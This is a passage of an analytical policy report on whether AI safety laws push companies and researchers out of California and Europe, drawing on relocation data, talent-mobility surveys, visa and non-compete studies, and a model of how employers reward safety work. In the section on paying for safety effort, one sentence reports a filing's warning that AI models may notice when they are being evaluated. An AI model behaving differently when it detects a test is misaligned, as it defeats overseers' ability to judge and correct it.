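Stories about single companies are weak evidence of how common departures are. In *Are Company Headquarters Leaving California?*, Bohn, Neumark and colleagues (2025) counted departures for the Public Policy Institute of California, using yearly records of every business site in the United States. They found that California had a small net loss of headquarters, which grew over the decade.

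Press reports give different totals because the institute corrected its data in July 2026. The correction changed some figures a great deal:

| California headquarters, 2011–2021 | Original figures, June 2025 | Corrected figures, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | More than 47,000 | More than 53,000 |
| Net number that left | 789 (1.9 percent) | 1,250 (2.3 percent) |
| Left in 2011 | About 150 | About 240 |
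| Left in 2021 | More than 200 | More than 400 |
| Arrived in 2011 | Almost 140 | Almost 230 |
| Arrived in 2021 | Just under 70 | Just under 200 |
| Founded | 7,250 | 23,800 |
| Closed | 12,700 | 16,500 |
| Headquarters jobs lost through moves | 77,600 (3.7 percent) | 83,200 (3.6 percent) |

An earlier Los Angeles Times article reported that 1,884 headquarters left California and 1,095 arrived. The difference is 789, so those totals come from the original data. In that data, closures also outnumbered foundings, which would mean California was losing headquarters even without any moves. In the corrected figures, companies founded 7,300 more headquarters than they closed, almost six times the net loss from moves.

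The number of company headquarters leaving California rose by about two-thirds between 2011 and 2021, while the number arriving fell. The net loss in 2021 was a little over 200, or roughly 0.4 percent of the state's headquarters. Federal statistics for 2023 show a net loss of 533 companies, according to an October 2026 overview in the Los Angeles Times, though that count is not limited to headquarters.

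Firms that moved their headquarters out of California mostly kept their other branches in the state, and they did not cut jobs there relative to firms whose headquarters stayed. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be moving executives to Austin and leaving the researchers in San Francisco.

The study leaves out any startup that moves its only office, for example to Texas, and this omission matters for young AI companies. Bohn and colleagues count a site as a headquarters only if the company has at least one other site, according to a technical appendix written before the correction.

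The rule also explains part of the gap between this study and a more pessimistic one. Vranich and Ohanian (2021), in *Why Company Headquarters Are Leaving California in Unprecedented Numbers*, reported that departures more than doubled in 2021 and blamed factors including taxes, regulation, and labour and energy costs. When Bohn and colleagues checked 30 randomly chosen smaller companies from a later version of that list, 12 had only one site, and they could not find another six in their data.

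Companies that left California tended to choose states with lower taxes and less regulation. The appendix compares the other 49 states, holding constant their distance, home values, education and number of existing headquarters. For each extra unit on an index of taxes and regulation, a state had about 12 fewer arrivals from California, compared with an average of 54 per state. Because the index combines taxes with regulation, this estimate can't separate their effects. A second test used the top rate of income tax instead and also found fewer moves to states where it was higher, which suggests that tax explains at least part of the pattern. If anything, companies leaving California favoured states with higher home values in these tests, so cheap housing doesn't appear to have attracted them.

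Companies that leave California cite taxes, housing, energy and construction costs as well as regulation. Much of the anger about regulation concerns the California Environmental Quality Act, under which lawsuits can delay building projects for years. By one count, the average California business faces 3,700 legal constraints, against a national median of 1,400. Texas, the most popular alternative, has about 2,900 and ranks fourth. SB 53 adds a few more constraints for a handful of very large companies.

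These data end in 2021, four years before California passed its AI law, so they can't show the law's effect. But several hundred headquarters leave California every year, so if a few AI companies announce that they are leaving, that would not by itself show that a safety law drove them out.

More recent evidence suggests that the largest companies are staying in California. The state had 69 S&P 500 headquarters in 2026, two more than a decade earlier, according to a University of California, Los Angeles forecast reported by Claremont McKenna College. Texas had 47.

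Aerospace companies, which also depend on scarce engineers, have been moving to California. Space Kinetic left New Mexico for a Los Angeles suburb because of what its co-founder called "talent density". Several of its neighbours keep their research in California but build factories in states such as Ohio, Arizona and Alabama for more land, cheaper sites or industrial workers. AI developers can divide their work in the same way, so a state can lose much of an industry's new construction even if no company leaves.

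### Founders leaving Europe

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then a draft. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. The next month more than 150 executives, from companies including Siemens, Renault and Heineken, signed an open letter warning that the draft could lead innovative companies to move their activities abroad.

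OpenAI stayed in the EU and later signed the code of practice. Meta also stayed but refused to sign it. Mistral, which had lobbied against strict rules for general-purpose models, kept its headquarters in Paris and raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a month after those rules took effect.

There is better evidence that Europe has lost startups in general. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that close to 30 percent of the "unicorns" (startups that reach a value of $1 billion) founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. The AI Act did not become law until 2024, so it cannot have caused these moves. Draghi's explanation included regulation, but also a shortage of capital for growing companies and a European market still divided by national rules. European companies also paid two to three times as much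 for electricity as American ones, which matters a good deal to firms that train large models.

People who argue that regulation drives AI companies away often cite surveys. In late 2022 the German organization appliedAI, working with national AI associations, asked 113 European AI startups about the draft EU AI Act. About 16 percent, or roughly 18 companies, said they were considering either giving up AI development or moving outside the EU. The survey combined these two very different plans into one answer.

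Such surveys tend to overstate how many companies will leave. Founders who are angry about a draft law are more likely to respond, and saying they are considering a move doesn't commit them to it. The founders were also reacting to a draft that legislators later changed. A third of them expected their products to count as high-risk, several times the share that the European Commission had forecast. If the Commission's forecast was closer, many of these companies feared duties that would never apply to them. It would be more useful to check the same companies two years later and count how many had left.

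### Products withheld from Europe

In Europe, companies have held back products. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. When it released Llama 3.2 that September, the licence barred people and companies based in the EU from using the multimodal versions directly, though they could still use the text-only ones.

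The dispute was about privacy law. Meta was unsure whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allowed it to train models on Europeans' public posts. It planned to release the models in Britain, whose law has nearly the same wording, so its complaint seems to have been about how European regulators applied the rules.

Apple announced in June 2024 that it would delay Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in the EU. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to open their systems to rivals. American iPhone users got the features in October 2024 and Europeans at the end of March 2025.

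The AI Act was not the main reason in either case, and neither company moved staff out of Europe because of the dispute. European users and businesses had to wait for the releases or go without them. A safety rule could have the same effect if it made a release risky or uncertain, so predictions that companies will withhold models from New York are more believable than predictions that laboratories will leave.

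Companies have occasionally withheld a product from individual American states. In 2018 Google did not offer users in Illinois or Texas a feature that matched their selfies with famous portraits. Both states regulate the use of face data. That feature was a free novelty, whereas withholding a leading AI model from New York would mean turning away some of the country's best-paying business customers.

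### What pollution rules did to trade

California's AI law has been in force for less than a year and places most of its duties on a handful of companies, so a comparison of jobs or investment before and after it would rely on very little data. Researchers have had decades to study how pollution rules affect industry.

A simple comparison of regulated and unregulated industries can mislead. Suppose half of an industry is dirty and spends 4 percent of its sales on pollution control, while the cleaner half spends 1 percent. The average is 2.5 percent. If a new rule drives the dirty half abroad, imports rise and the average cost for the remaining firms falls to 1 percent. A researcher who looked only at the averages would conclude that imports grew as regulation became cheaper, when they actually grew because regulation became more expensive.

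Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor addressed this problem in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008). They studied US trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986, comparing each industry with itself over time to remove lasting differences between industries such as cement and clothing. They then predicted each industry's pollution-control costs from the states where its plants were concentrated. An industry with plants in states that had strong incentives to tighten their rules, such as heavy pollution from other industries, would face higher costs for reasons unrelated to its own trade.

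The industries whose pollution costs rose most had the largest increases in net imports. For the average industry, regulation accounted for about a tenth of the growth in trade over the period. A 2017 review of this kind of research by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, cited in Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness.

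The result may not carry over to AI. Pollution rules apply to the factory, so a foreign producer could sell the same goods in America without following them. Most frontier AI laws apply to the sale, so companies have much less to gain by producing elsewhere. But a trained model crosses borders far more easily than cement, so an AI rule that applied only to development might have a larger effect than pollution rules did.

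Levinson and Taylor also measured imports, which can grow without any factory moving because a foreign competitor may expand while an American one shrinks. A state that tracked only departing AI companies would miss this kind of loss.

### What privacy law did to investment

The GDPR is a closer match for AI regulation because it governs digital companies and applies to any company that serves people in the EU, wherever it is based. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compares venture investment in EU and American technology companies before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018.

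This estimate of the GDPR's effect on investment uses difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in Europe with the change in the United States. If the number of deals fell by 5 percent in Europe and rose by 10 percent in the United States, the estimated effect would be a reduction of about 15 percentage points. The estimate is valid only if investment in both places would have followed the same path without the law. An American boom unrelated to privacy would make the GDPR look more harmful than it was.

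"The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment" estimated that, relative to the United States, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6 percent and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6 percent. These effects are large for a law that companies could not avoid by moving. They probably arose because young companies sell mostly at home. If a startup in Berlin earns 90 percent of its revenue in the EU and one in Boston earns 10 percent there, the law affects the Berlin startup much more, and investors will take that into account.

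Abiri argues that investment flows toward regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty. The GDPR study suggests the opposite, at least for the law's first months. Investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would enforce the law, in which case some of the missing deals were only delayed. The study covers too short a period to tell, and it counted deals rather than companies that moved.

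Frontier AI laws should affect investment less than the GDPR did. The GDPR applied to almost every startup that handled personal data, while the three American state laws mostly bind a few very large developers. These developers sell worldwide, so one in San Francisco and one in Austin probably earn similar shares of their revenue in California, and SB 53 gives investors little reason to prefer the one in Austin. Europe's AI Act is more likely to affect investment as the GDPR did, because its basic duties cover smaller providers too.

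## Where AI researchers choose to work

A region could keep all its AI companies' headquarters and still lose many of their researchers, because a researcher can move more easily than a company can. A company that moves has to persuade most of its staff to come or find replacements, while a researcher needs only a job offer and, for a move abroad, permission to work there. Moving would cost the invented company in the earlier example $250 million over five years. If relocating one researcher costs $100,000, the same money would pay for 2,500 researchers to move.

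Employers can also open an office where researchers already live, which costs much less than moving a laboratory and lets the company keep its existing operations at home. In December 2024 OpenAI hired three Google DeepMind researchers in Zurich and announced an office there. About six months later all three left for Meta.

A safety rule could therefore shift where research happens without any headquarters moving. Researchers might dislike the rule and look for work elsewhere, or employers might create new jobs elsewhere and researchers might follow.

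### What researchers say they want

The most detailed survey of researchers' preferences dates from 2019, before any of the frontier AI laws. For *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues contacted 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Of these, 524 completed the survey, including 209 in the United States.

Respondents first chose the countries they had a greater than 25 percent likelihood of moving to within three years. Of those living outside the United States, 58 percent chose it. Britain came next with 35 percent, then Canada with 28, Switzerland with 25 and France with 16. Few researchers overall chose China, but 53 percent of those with a first degree from China said they might move there. Among researchers already in the United States, 37 percent chose no country, a higher share than among those living anywhere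 else. These figures overstate how many people will move, since someone who sees a 30 percent chance of moving to Canada will probably not go.

The survey then asked what mattered when considering a move to another country. Respondents could choose as many answers as they liked:

| Factor | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Good professional opportunities and environment | 91% |
| Lifestyle and culture | 79% |
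| Political climate of the destination | 66% |
| Friends, family or other personal relations there | 60% |
| Ease of immigration, or incentives to move | 47% |
| Immigration difficulties in the present country | 24% |

The survey's options did not include safety rules or any other regulation. The closest was political climate, which a respondent might have chosen because of an election, a war or the treatment of minorities. Respondents could write in another answer, but few people write in something the survey has not brought to mind.

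A third question was about serious problems for AI research in the respondent's own country. The options included funding, visas, a shortage of top researchers and the political climate, but again not regulation. In the United States 69 percent chose visa and immigration problems, compared with 44 percent in Britain, 29 percent in Canada and between 10 and 18 percent in Switzerland, China, Germany and France. These answers suggest that researchers notice government rules that determine whether they or their colleagues can take a job.

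The sample probably differs from the staff of a frontier developer. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities and had fewer citations. The survey also did not list pay as a separate option, although respondents could count it under professional opportunities.

Lang, Zhukov and colleagues (2025), in the Boston Consulting Group report *Where Will Tomorrow's AI Geniuses Go?*, asked 40 senior recruiters in May 2025 for the main factor that draws foreign AI workers to the United States. Pay came first with 53 percent, followed by career growth with 30 percent, immigration opportunities with 10 percent and quality of life with 8 percent. Safety rules were not among the answers. The sample is small, and recruiters see only people who are already considering a job.

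The pay gap could explain much of that answer. Lang and colleagues found that technical AI roles paid an average of about $267,000 at five American companies and $134,000 at five foreign ones, excluding bonuses and shares. A researcher would have to object strongly to an American rule to give up half their salary over it. University researchers would lose less by moving. The same report puts average postdoctoral pay, adjusted for living costs, at $73,000 in leading American departments and $70,000 in foreign ones. A rule that burdened both groups equally would therefore be more likely to drive away the academics.

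Researchers can also expect a country to excel in science without being willing to move there. Zwetsloot and colleagues cite a 2012 survey of 2,314 *Nature* readers. More than 60 percent expected China to produce the best biological and physical science by 2020, but only 8 percent said they would move there.

### Where researchers have gone

The newest data on where researchers work show China overtaking the United States. For the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang tracked where researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS worked the following year. The figures below come from Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* and The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. They use where a researcher earned a first degree as a proxy for origin.

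| | 2022 conference | 2025 conference |
|---|---|---|
| Authors tracked | 3,153 | 10,280 |
| Share working in the United States | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| Share working in China | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| Authors with a first degree from China | 1,460 | 5,903 |
| Share of these working in China | 57% | 69% |
| Authors with a first degree from the United States | 623 | 1,369 |
| Share of these working in the United States | About 90% | About 90% |

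The American share could fall this far without researchers leaving. The number of tracked authors working in the United States rose from about 1,500 to 3,500, but the number in China grew nearly fivefold. Chinese universities produced many more researchers, and a larger proportion of them stayed in China. Both counts grew partly because the conference had more than twice as many authors in 2025. Ma and Yang could track only authors with a public profile of their education and employment, about 40 percent of the 2025 total.

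Few Chinese researchers seem to have returned to China from the United States. For each one who had moved back, 30 were working in the United States in 2025, according to EdexLive's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives*. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tracked 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers at that year's NeurIPS. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere. On average, fewer than 2 percent of the group left for China each year, while hostility between the two governments grew.

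Johnston and Zegart's *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* seems to report the opposite, but it covers contributors to the work of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, who were likely to live in China anyway. Of those who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China, and most of the 13 who had spent at least five years in the United States had returned. Sheehan and Zhuang chose their sample by where people started, so their figures are a much better measure of how many leave.

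Other data suggest that the United States is attracting fewer newcomers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses records of people who write AI papers, file patents or release models, but excludes talent in China. The net flow into the United States (arrivals minus departures), averaged over 12 months, fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. The report's headline is that the number of researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, but a fall in net flow need not mean a similar fall in arrivals. For example, if arrivals fell from 1,000 to 980 while departures rose from 700 to 950, net flow would drop from 300 to 30, a fall of 90 percent, although arrivals had fallen by only 2 percent.

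A broader measure shows a milder decline. BCG's *Global Mobility Has Slowed, but the Race for AI Talent Has Not* (2026) counts anyone with a degree and at least one listed AI skill, such as data science. By that definition, about 315,000 people moved between countries in 2025, 12 percent fewer than in 2024. The United States strengthened its lead among highly skilled workers in general but not among those with AI skills. Many of these people use AI tools in ordinary businesses, so the count provides little evidence about the few thousand who could train a frontier model.

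None of these sources records why people moved, and the timing gives little reason to attribute the moves to safety rules. Lang and colleagues found that the number of AI specialists coming to the United States began falling more than two years before the policy changes of 2025, mainly because technology companies were hiring less. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, after most of these data end. The data also compare countries, so they would not show a researcher's move from San Francisco to Seattle.

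### Visa limits and hiring abroad

Immigration limits are the best-measured case of a government rule moving skilled jobs. The H-1B visa lets an American employer hire a foreign graduate for three years, with one renewal. Congress caps the number of new visas for private companies each year. The cap fell from 195,000, which applications had never reached, to 65,000 in fiscal year 2004. The government later added 20,000 for people with graduate degrees.

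Some companies responded to visa restrictions by hiring abroad. Microsoft, for example, opened a development centre in Vancouver in 2007 after it had trouble getting visas. *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon, 2020) examines how common this was by combining visa records with confidential government data on 2,263 American multinationals and their staff in each country.

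The first method compared companies that relied heavily on the visas with companies that did not. A company must file a labour application before requesting a visa, and the government does not limit these applications, so they show how many foreign workers the company wanted. Glennon divided the number of applications each company filed in 2001 by its number of American employees. The lower cap should have affected companies with a high ratio much more than companies that had filed none.

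Before 2004, foreign employment followed similar paths at the companies most dependent on the visas and at companies with no filings. Afterwards, it rose 27 percent in the first group relative to the second. The effect grew over the following years, and the number of research staff abroad also rose. Companies expanded existing offices and opened offices in new countries. Most of the growth was in Canada, India and China.

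Companies that depended on H-1B visas might have expanded abroad for some other reason, such as the rise of India's software industry. Glennon's second method addresses this by using the visa lottery. In April 2007 and April 2008, the government received too many petitions in the first few days and chose among them at random, so two similar companies could end up with different numbers of visas by luck. As with the first method, the companies that lost out hired more people abroad.

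Companies hired an average of 0.4 people abroad for each rejected visa, and the most international companies hired 0.9, according to the version of the study that Glennon published in 2024. The remaining jobs did not necessarily go to Americans, because companies may have left them empty or dropped the projects.

Frontier developers probably resemble the second kind of company, since several already have research offices in Europe. But a visa limit gives an employer an unusually strong reason to hire abroad, because it cannot employ a particular person in the United States but can employ them in, say, Vancouver. A safety rule does not stop the researcher from working, and if it is a market-access rule, opening a foreign office does not remove the company's duty to comply. Glennon's numbers measure how readily companies move skilled jobs abroad when doing so avoids the restriction, so they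 should not be used to predict the effect of a reporting requirement.

The United States has since made these visas harder to get. In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B petition for a worker outside the country. The order was set to last 12 months unless extended. Glennon reports that the filing fee in 2017 was at most $6,460, excluding legal fees. The government also weighted the 2026 lottery toward better-paid applicants, giving workers at the highest of four wage levels four entries and those at the lowest level one.

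These changes favour rich laboratories over other employers of AI researchers. Spread over a three-year visa, the $100,000 fee comes to about $33,000 a year. That adds 12 percent to the average salary of $267,000 at the American companies in Lang and colleagues' sample, but 26 percent to a startup's salary of $130,000. Universities are exempt from the lottery but must pay the fee when they recruit from abroad. Lang and colleagues also mention a 2025 suspension of new student and exchange visas and plans to restrict foreign graduates' work after their studies. Foreign nationals earned 55 percent of American doctorates in computer science and mathematics in 2023, so fewer foreign students now would mean fewer researchers in five or ten years.

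Glennon's results suggest that some of the jobs will go to Canada and India. The Carnegie figures cannot yet show whether this is happening, because many of the researchers in them chose to study or work in the United States before the rules changed. If AI employment abroad does grow in the next few years, an analyst who ignored the visa changes could easily but wrongly attribute the growth to state safety laws that began at nearly the same time.

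### Restrictions on stem cell research

Stem cell research is a closer match in one respect, because the government restricted the science itself on ethical grounds. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to existing cell lines. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money. Many in the field predicted that researchers would leave for countries with more permissive rules, such as Britain.

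Aaron Levine tested this prediction in *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (2006) by surveying stem cell scientists and researchers in less contested areas of biomedicine. The stem cell scientists reported more job offers, particularly from abroad, which suggests that foreign institutions saw an opportunity to recruit them.

Not every scientist who receives a foreign offer leaves, however. Suppose that 20% of stem cell scientists and 5% of other scientists receive a foreign offer, and that a tenth of those with offers in each group accept. Stem cell scientists are then four times as likely to receive an offer, but only 2% of them leave. Judging by the other group, 0.5% would have left anyway, so the restriction accounts for the loss of at most 1.5% of stem cell scientists. Even that might be too high, because stem cell research was growing fast and foreign universities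 would have wanted these scientists even without the restriction.

In 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion in bonds for stem cell research, which gave scientists in other states a reason to move there. A national restriction on AI research could similarly lead researchers to move abroad if other governments paid them to come. Lang and colleagues report that in May 2025 the EU allocated about $585 million over two years to attract foreign researchers in all fields.

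American scientists outside AI are now responding to such offers. The Los Angeles Times article *Meet the researchers leaving the U.S. over Trump's funding cuts* (2026) describes a marine scientist who left the University of California, Santa Barbara, for Helsinki after two years of delayed grants, and a government researcher who moved to Birmingham, England, after officials asked her to remove references to climate change from websites. Physicists who finished their doctorates in 2025 left the country at the highest rate in 30 years. Nobody has a reliable count of departures across all fields, but these cases show that some scientists leave when they lose their funding or feel that politicians are interfering with their work.

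The limits on stem cell research are only partly comparable to AI safety laws. Stem cell scientists who depended on federal grants could not use that money for certain experiments. SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois do not restrict which experiments researchers can run, and frontier developers pay for their own research. Newsom's proposed cap on AI systems that build better AI systems would be a closer parallel, since it would stop some researchers from pursuing the work that interests them most. Stem cell scientists' experience suggests that foreign recruiters would quickly try to hire those researchers.

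### Non-compete clauses

A researcher who wants to change jobs without leaving the region may be bound by a non-compete clause, which forbids an employee to work for a rival for some time after leaving, often a year. California has refused to enforce most such clauses since the nineteenth century, so an engineer at a San Francisco laboratory can usually join a competitor immediately. The old employer can still sue over stolen trade secrets.

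Freedom to change jobs helps knowledge spread between companies. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) reviews earlier research on "learning by hiring", in which a company gains technical knowledge by recruiting engineers from companies that have it. The same research found that limits on job changes make it harder for companies to absorb outside knowledge.

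Michigan provided a natural experiment on whether these clauses also affect where people live. The state had long banned non-competes, but in 1985 its legislature repealed the ban, apparently by accident, while rewriting its antitrust law. Employers could then enforce the clauses. In *Regional disadvantage?* (2015), Matt Marx, Jasjit Singh and Lee Fleming used patent records, which list inventors' addresses and employers, to follow inventors before and after the change. They compared Michigan with states that still did not enforce non-competes.

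After Michigan began enforcing non-compete clauses, inventors became more likely to leave for states that did not. The effect was stronger among inventors whose patents were cited more often and among those with more collaborators, so Michigan was losing some of its most valuable people. An inventor bound by a non-compete could wait for it to expire, change fields, or move to a state whose courts would not enforce it. Moving is especially attractive to someone whom many companies want to hire.

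The Michigan study shows that skilled workers can respond to a law by moving between states when it affects their own careers. But the study covers inventors in the 1980s and 1990s, many of them in or near the car industry, and a contract rule is quite different from a safety rule. Safety laws mostly put duties on the employer, so a researcher may hardly notice them.

California's ban also makes it riskier for a company to move away. Suppose a laboratory tells 500 researchers to relocate to Texas and 200 refuse. Nearby rivals can hire all 200 immediately, and the researchers bring much of what they have learned. If finding and training each replacement costs $500,000, the company must spend $100 million, as much as the entire one-time cost of moving in the earlier example. The 200 researchers stay in California, where they may also consider how seriously each employer takes safety and can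 choose between them without moving.

### The EU's exemption for research

The three American state laws rarely affect academics because they apply only to models trained with enormous computing power. The EU AI Act also covers models trained with less, and some legal scholars worry that it could burden university researchers.

The Act exempts AI systems and models built and put into service solely for scientific research. A second exemption covers research and testing before a product reaches the market. But Wernick and Meding (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that a researcher may lose this protection by publishing a model.

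They argue that the Act could apply to machine learning researchers who publish their models, which is normal practice in the field. Leading conferences encourage researchers to release their code and model when they submit a paper, usually on a public site such as GitHub or Hugging Face. Under the Act, supplying a model in the EU can count as making it available on the market even if it is free. The exemption for scientific research covers putting a model into service but doesn't mention publishing it. A laboratory that builds a medical diagnosis system and uses it only for its own experiments would be exempt. If it uploads the same system for others to test, it might have to meet the duties of a commercial provider, including risk management and documentation throughout the system's life.

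Developers who release AI under an open-source licence can still have duties under the EU AI Act. The Act's open-source exemption excludes high-risk systems, and it frees developers of open general-purpose models from only some of their duties. Fines for breaking the rules on high-risk systems can reach €15 million.

There are good reasons to doubt that courts would read the law this way. The Act defines making something available on the market as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", and a doctoral student who posts code probably isn't doing that. EU law also protects scientific freedom as a fundamental right, and the European Commission has said that the Act does not apply to research before a system is marketed or put into operation. Wernick and Meding reply that EU law sometimes treats non-profit bodies as commercial, and that excluding all public institutions would defeat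 the purpose of an act that regulates how police forces and schools use AI. But they accept that regulators are unlikely to prioritize research organizations. They worry mainly that cautious university lawyers will advise against publishing.

The problem also affects fewer researchers than Wernick and Meding's argument might suggest. Much academic work falls outside the regulated categories, and training a general-purpose model costs more than most university groups can afford. Because the EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, the heaviest duties they describe do not yet apply. They estimate a more than 50 percent chance that the Act will influence research, mainly by analogy with the GDPR, whose effects on medical research became clear only after several years.

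Wernick and Meding give no example of a researcher who has left the EU because of the Act. Ma and Yang describe Europe as faltering in the competition for top AI researchers, while BCG found that continental Europe gained ground in 2025 among people with doctorates who moved between countries. Both findings can be true because BCG's figures cover every academic field, but neither isolates the effect of the Act.

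Moving would often not help a researcher, because the Act applies to models offered in the EU, wherever they were developed. A scientist who left Munich for Boston and uploaded the same model for Europeans to download would face the same legal question. It would be much easier to stay in Munich and publish the paper without the model. If the exemption does harm European science, the first sign will probably be that researchers release fewer models.

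## How employers pay for safety effort

A safety law puts duties on a company, but its engineers and researchers do the work, and what they do depends partly on what earns them money and promotion. Safety effort is the staff time and resources spent making a model less likely to cause harm, whether by safety specialists or by others who build it. Employers find this effort hard to reward because they can't easily observe the accidents it prevents. If a team spends three months making a model harder to misuse and nobody then misuses it, its manager can't easily tell whether the team prevented a disaster or wasted its time. A team working on capability can usually show a higher benchmark score within weeks.

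Developers' safety tests of their models are an unreliable basis for setting pay. Before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic warned investors in a filing that models may notice when the company is evaluating them, which limits how well it can judge their safety. The filing also describes safety work as "resource-intensive" and its returns as unclear, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

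### The multitask problem

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs in which an employer can measure one task much better than another. Paying for the measurable task draws effort away from the one that is hard to measure, which is called a multitask problem. In one of their examples, a school pays teachers for their students' test scores. The teachers may then spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on creative thinking and writing. One teacher in South Carolina went further in 1989 and gave students answers to the state tests to improve her own performance rating.

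A simplified version of the model has one worker at an AI developer, who divides effort between capability and safety. It uses these symbols:

- e₁ is the worker's capability effort and e₂ is the worker's safety effort.
- b₁ and b₂ are what the worker gains from each extra unit of capability and safety effort. They include bonuses, better chances of promotion and anything else the worker values.
- g is the degree to which work on one task makes the other more tiring or difficult. At zero the tasks do not interfere with each other, and near 1 they compete for almost all the same time and attention.

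The worker's effort has a personal cost, which the model expresses in money:

cost = (e₁² + e₂²)/2 + g·e₁·e₂

The squares mean that each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before. The worker chooses e₁ and e₂ to make b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ minus this cost as large as possible. A fixed salary drops out of the calculation because it is the same whatever the worker does. At the best choice, one more unit of either task earns exactly what it costs:

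b₁ = e₁ + g·e₂

b₂ = e₂ + g·e₁

Solving the two equations together gives:

e₂ = (b₂ − g·b₁)/(1 − g²)

e₁ = (b₁ − g·b₂)/(1 − g²)

Safety effort therefore falls when the employer pays more for capability, even if pay for safety stays the same. Suppose that g = 0.5, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0.6. Safety then pays 60 percent as much as capability, but the worker puts only a seventh as much effort into it. Small changes in pay have large effects:

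| Pay for capability (b₁) | Pay for safety (b₂) | Capability effort (e₁) | Safety effort (e₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.933 | 0.133 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.267 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.400 |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.200 | 0 |

An employer can double safety effort by cutting the reward for capability by a fifth, even if it cannot measure safety any better. Raising that reward by a fifth reduces safety effort to zero, and a rival's job offer can do the same.

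Safety work usually earns a smaller reward than other work because employers measure it badly. For tasks that do not interfere with each other, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the best rate of pay is B/(1 + r·c·σ²), where B is the value of a unit of effort to the employer, r is the worker's dislike of risk, c is how quickly extra effort gets harder for the worker, and σ² is the variance of the random error in the measure. If B, r and c all equal 1, a task with an error variance of 0.25 should earn 0.8 per unit and a task with a variance of 4 should earn 0.2, a fourfold difference in pay for two tasks the employer values equally.

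Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the employer should pay a fixed wage with no bonus when the two tasks compete completely for the worker's attention, the employer can't measure one of them, and the project is worthless without it. Any bonus for the measured task would then drive effort on the other to zero. They assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it however the employer asks. The simplified version leaves this out, so its worker does nothing without a bonus. That is too pessimistic about researchers who care about safety, some of whom accept lower pay to work on it.

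The model's result also depends on g being positive. If work on one task makes the other easier, g is negative. With g at −0.5 and the original rates of pay, safety effort would be 1.467, eleven times as high, and a capability bonus would increase it. The sign probably varies with the kind of work. Research into why an AI model misbehaves may well help improve its capabilities, whereas another month of testing mostly takes time from other projects. There seem to be no published estimates of g for AI developers, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism and do not predict its size.

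### Salary, monitoring and promotion

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job, with strong bonuses, and hard-to-measure tasks in another, with weaker ones. For an AI developer, that means a separate safety team on salary. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a "Head of Preparedness" to reduce the risks from its models, at $555,000 a year plus equity (Singh, 2025, *OpenAI sets new record for highest employee pay in tech startup history*). The salary pays for attention to safety without anyone having to count prevented accidents, but the equity gives the holder a stake in the company's growth.

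Employers who pay a salary usually also monitor the work by reviewing code, reading test plans and asking questions. This rewards visible diligence, so staff can benefit from writing long reports or choosing safety projects that their manager will understand. Having a separate safety team also doesn't change the incentives of the engineers who train the model. If those engineers earn bonuses for making the model more capable, they have little reason to report an odd result to the safety team before a deadline.

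Promotion lets managers consider several years of someone's judgement instead of one quarter's numbers. But senior managers notice a successful launch more readily than a sensible delay. A safety researcher who hopes for promotion may avoid disagreeing with the executive who will decide on it, and an engineer may move to another team before anyone discovers the weaknesses in an earlier project.

### Bonuses tied to safety measures

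A safety bonus rewards staff for the measured result, whether or not safety improves. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office reported concerns that workplace bonuses for low injury rates can discourage workers from reporting injuries. An AI developer that paid bonuses for low incident counts could likewise discourage staff from reporting incidents. If it paid for good scores on safety tests, staff could raise the scores by training the model on similar questions.

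Paying for inputs avoids some of this but lets managers game the measure in other ways. Anthropic disclosed that about 6 percent of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026. If bonuses depended on that figure, managers could raise it by relabelling research that serves both safety and other purposes as safety work.

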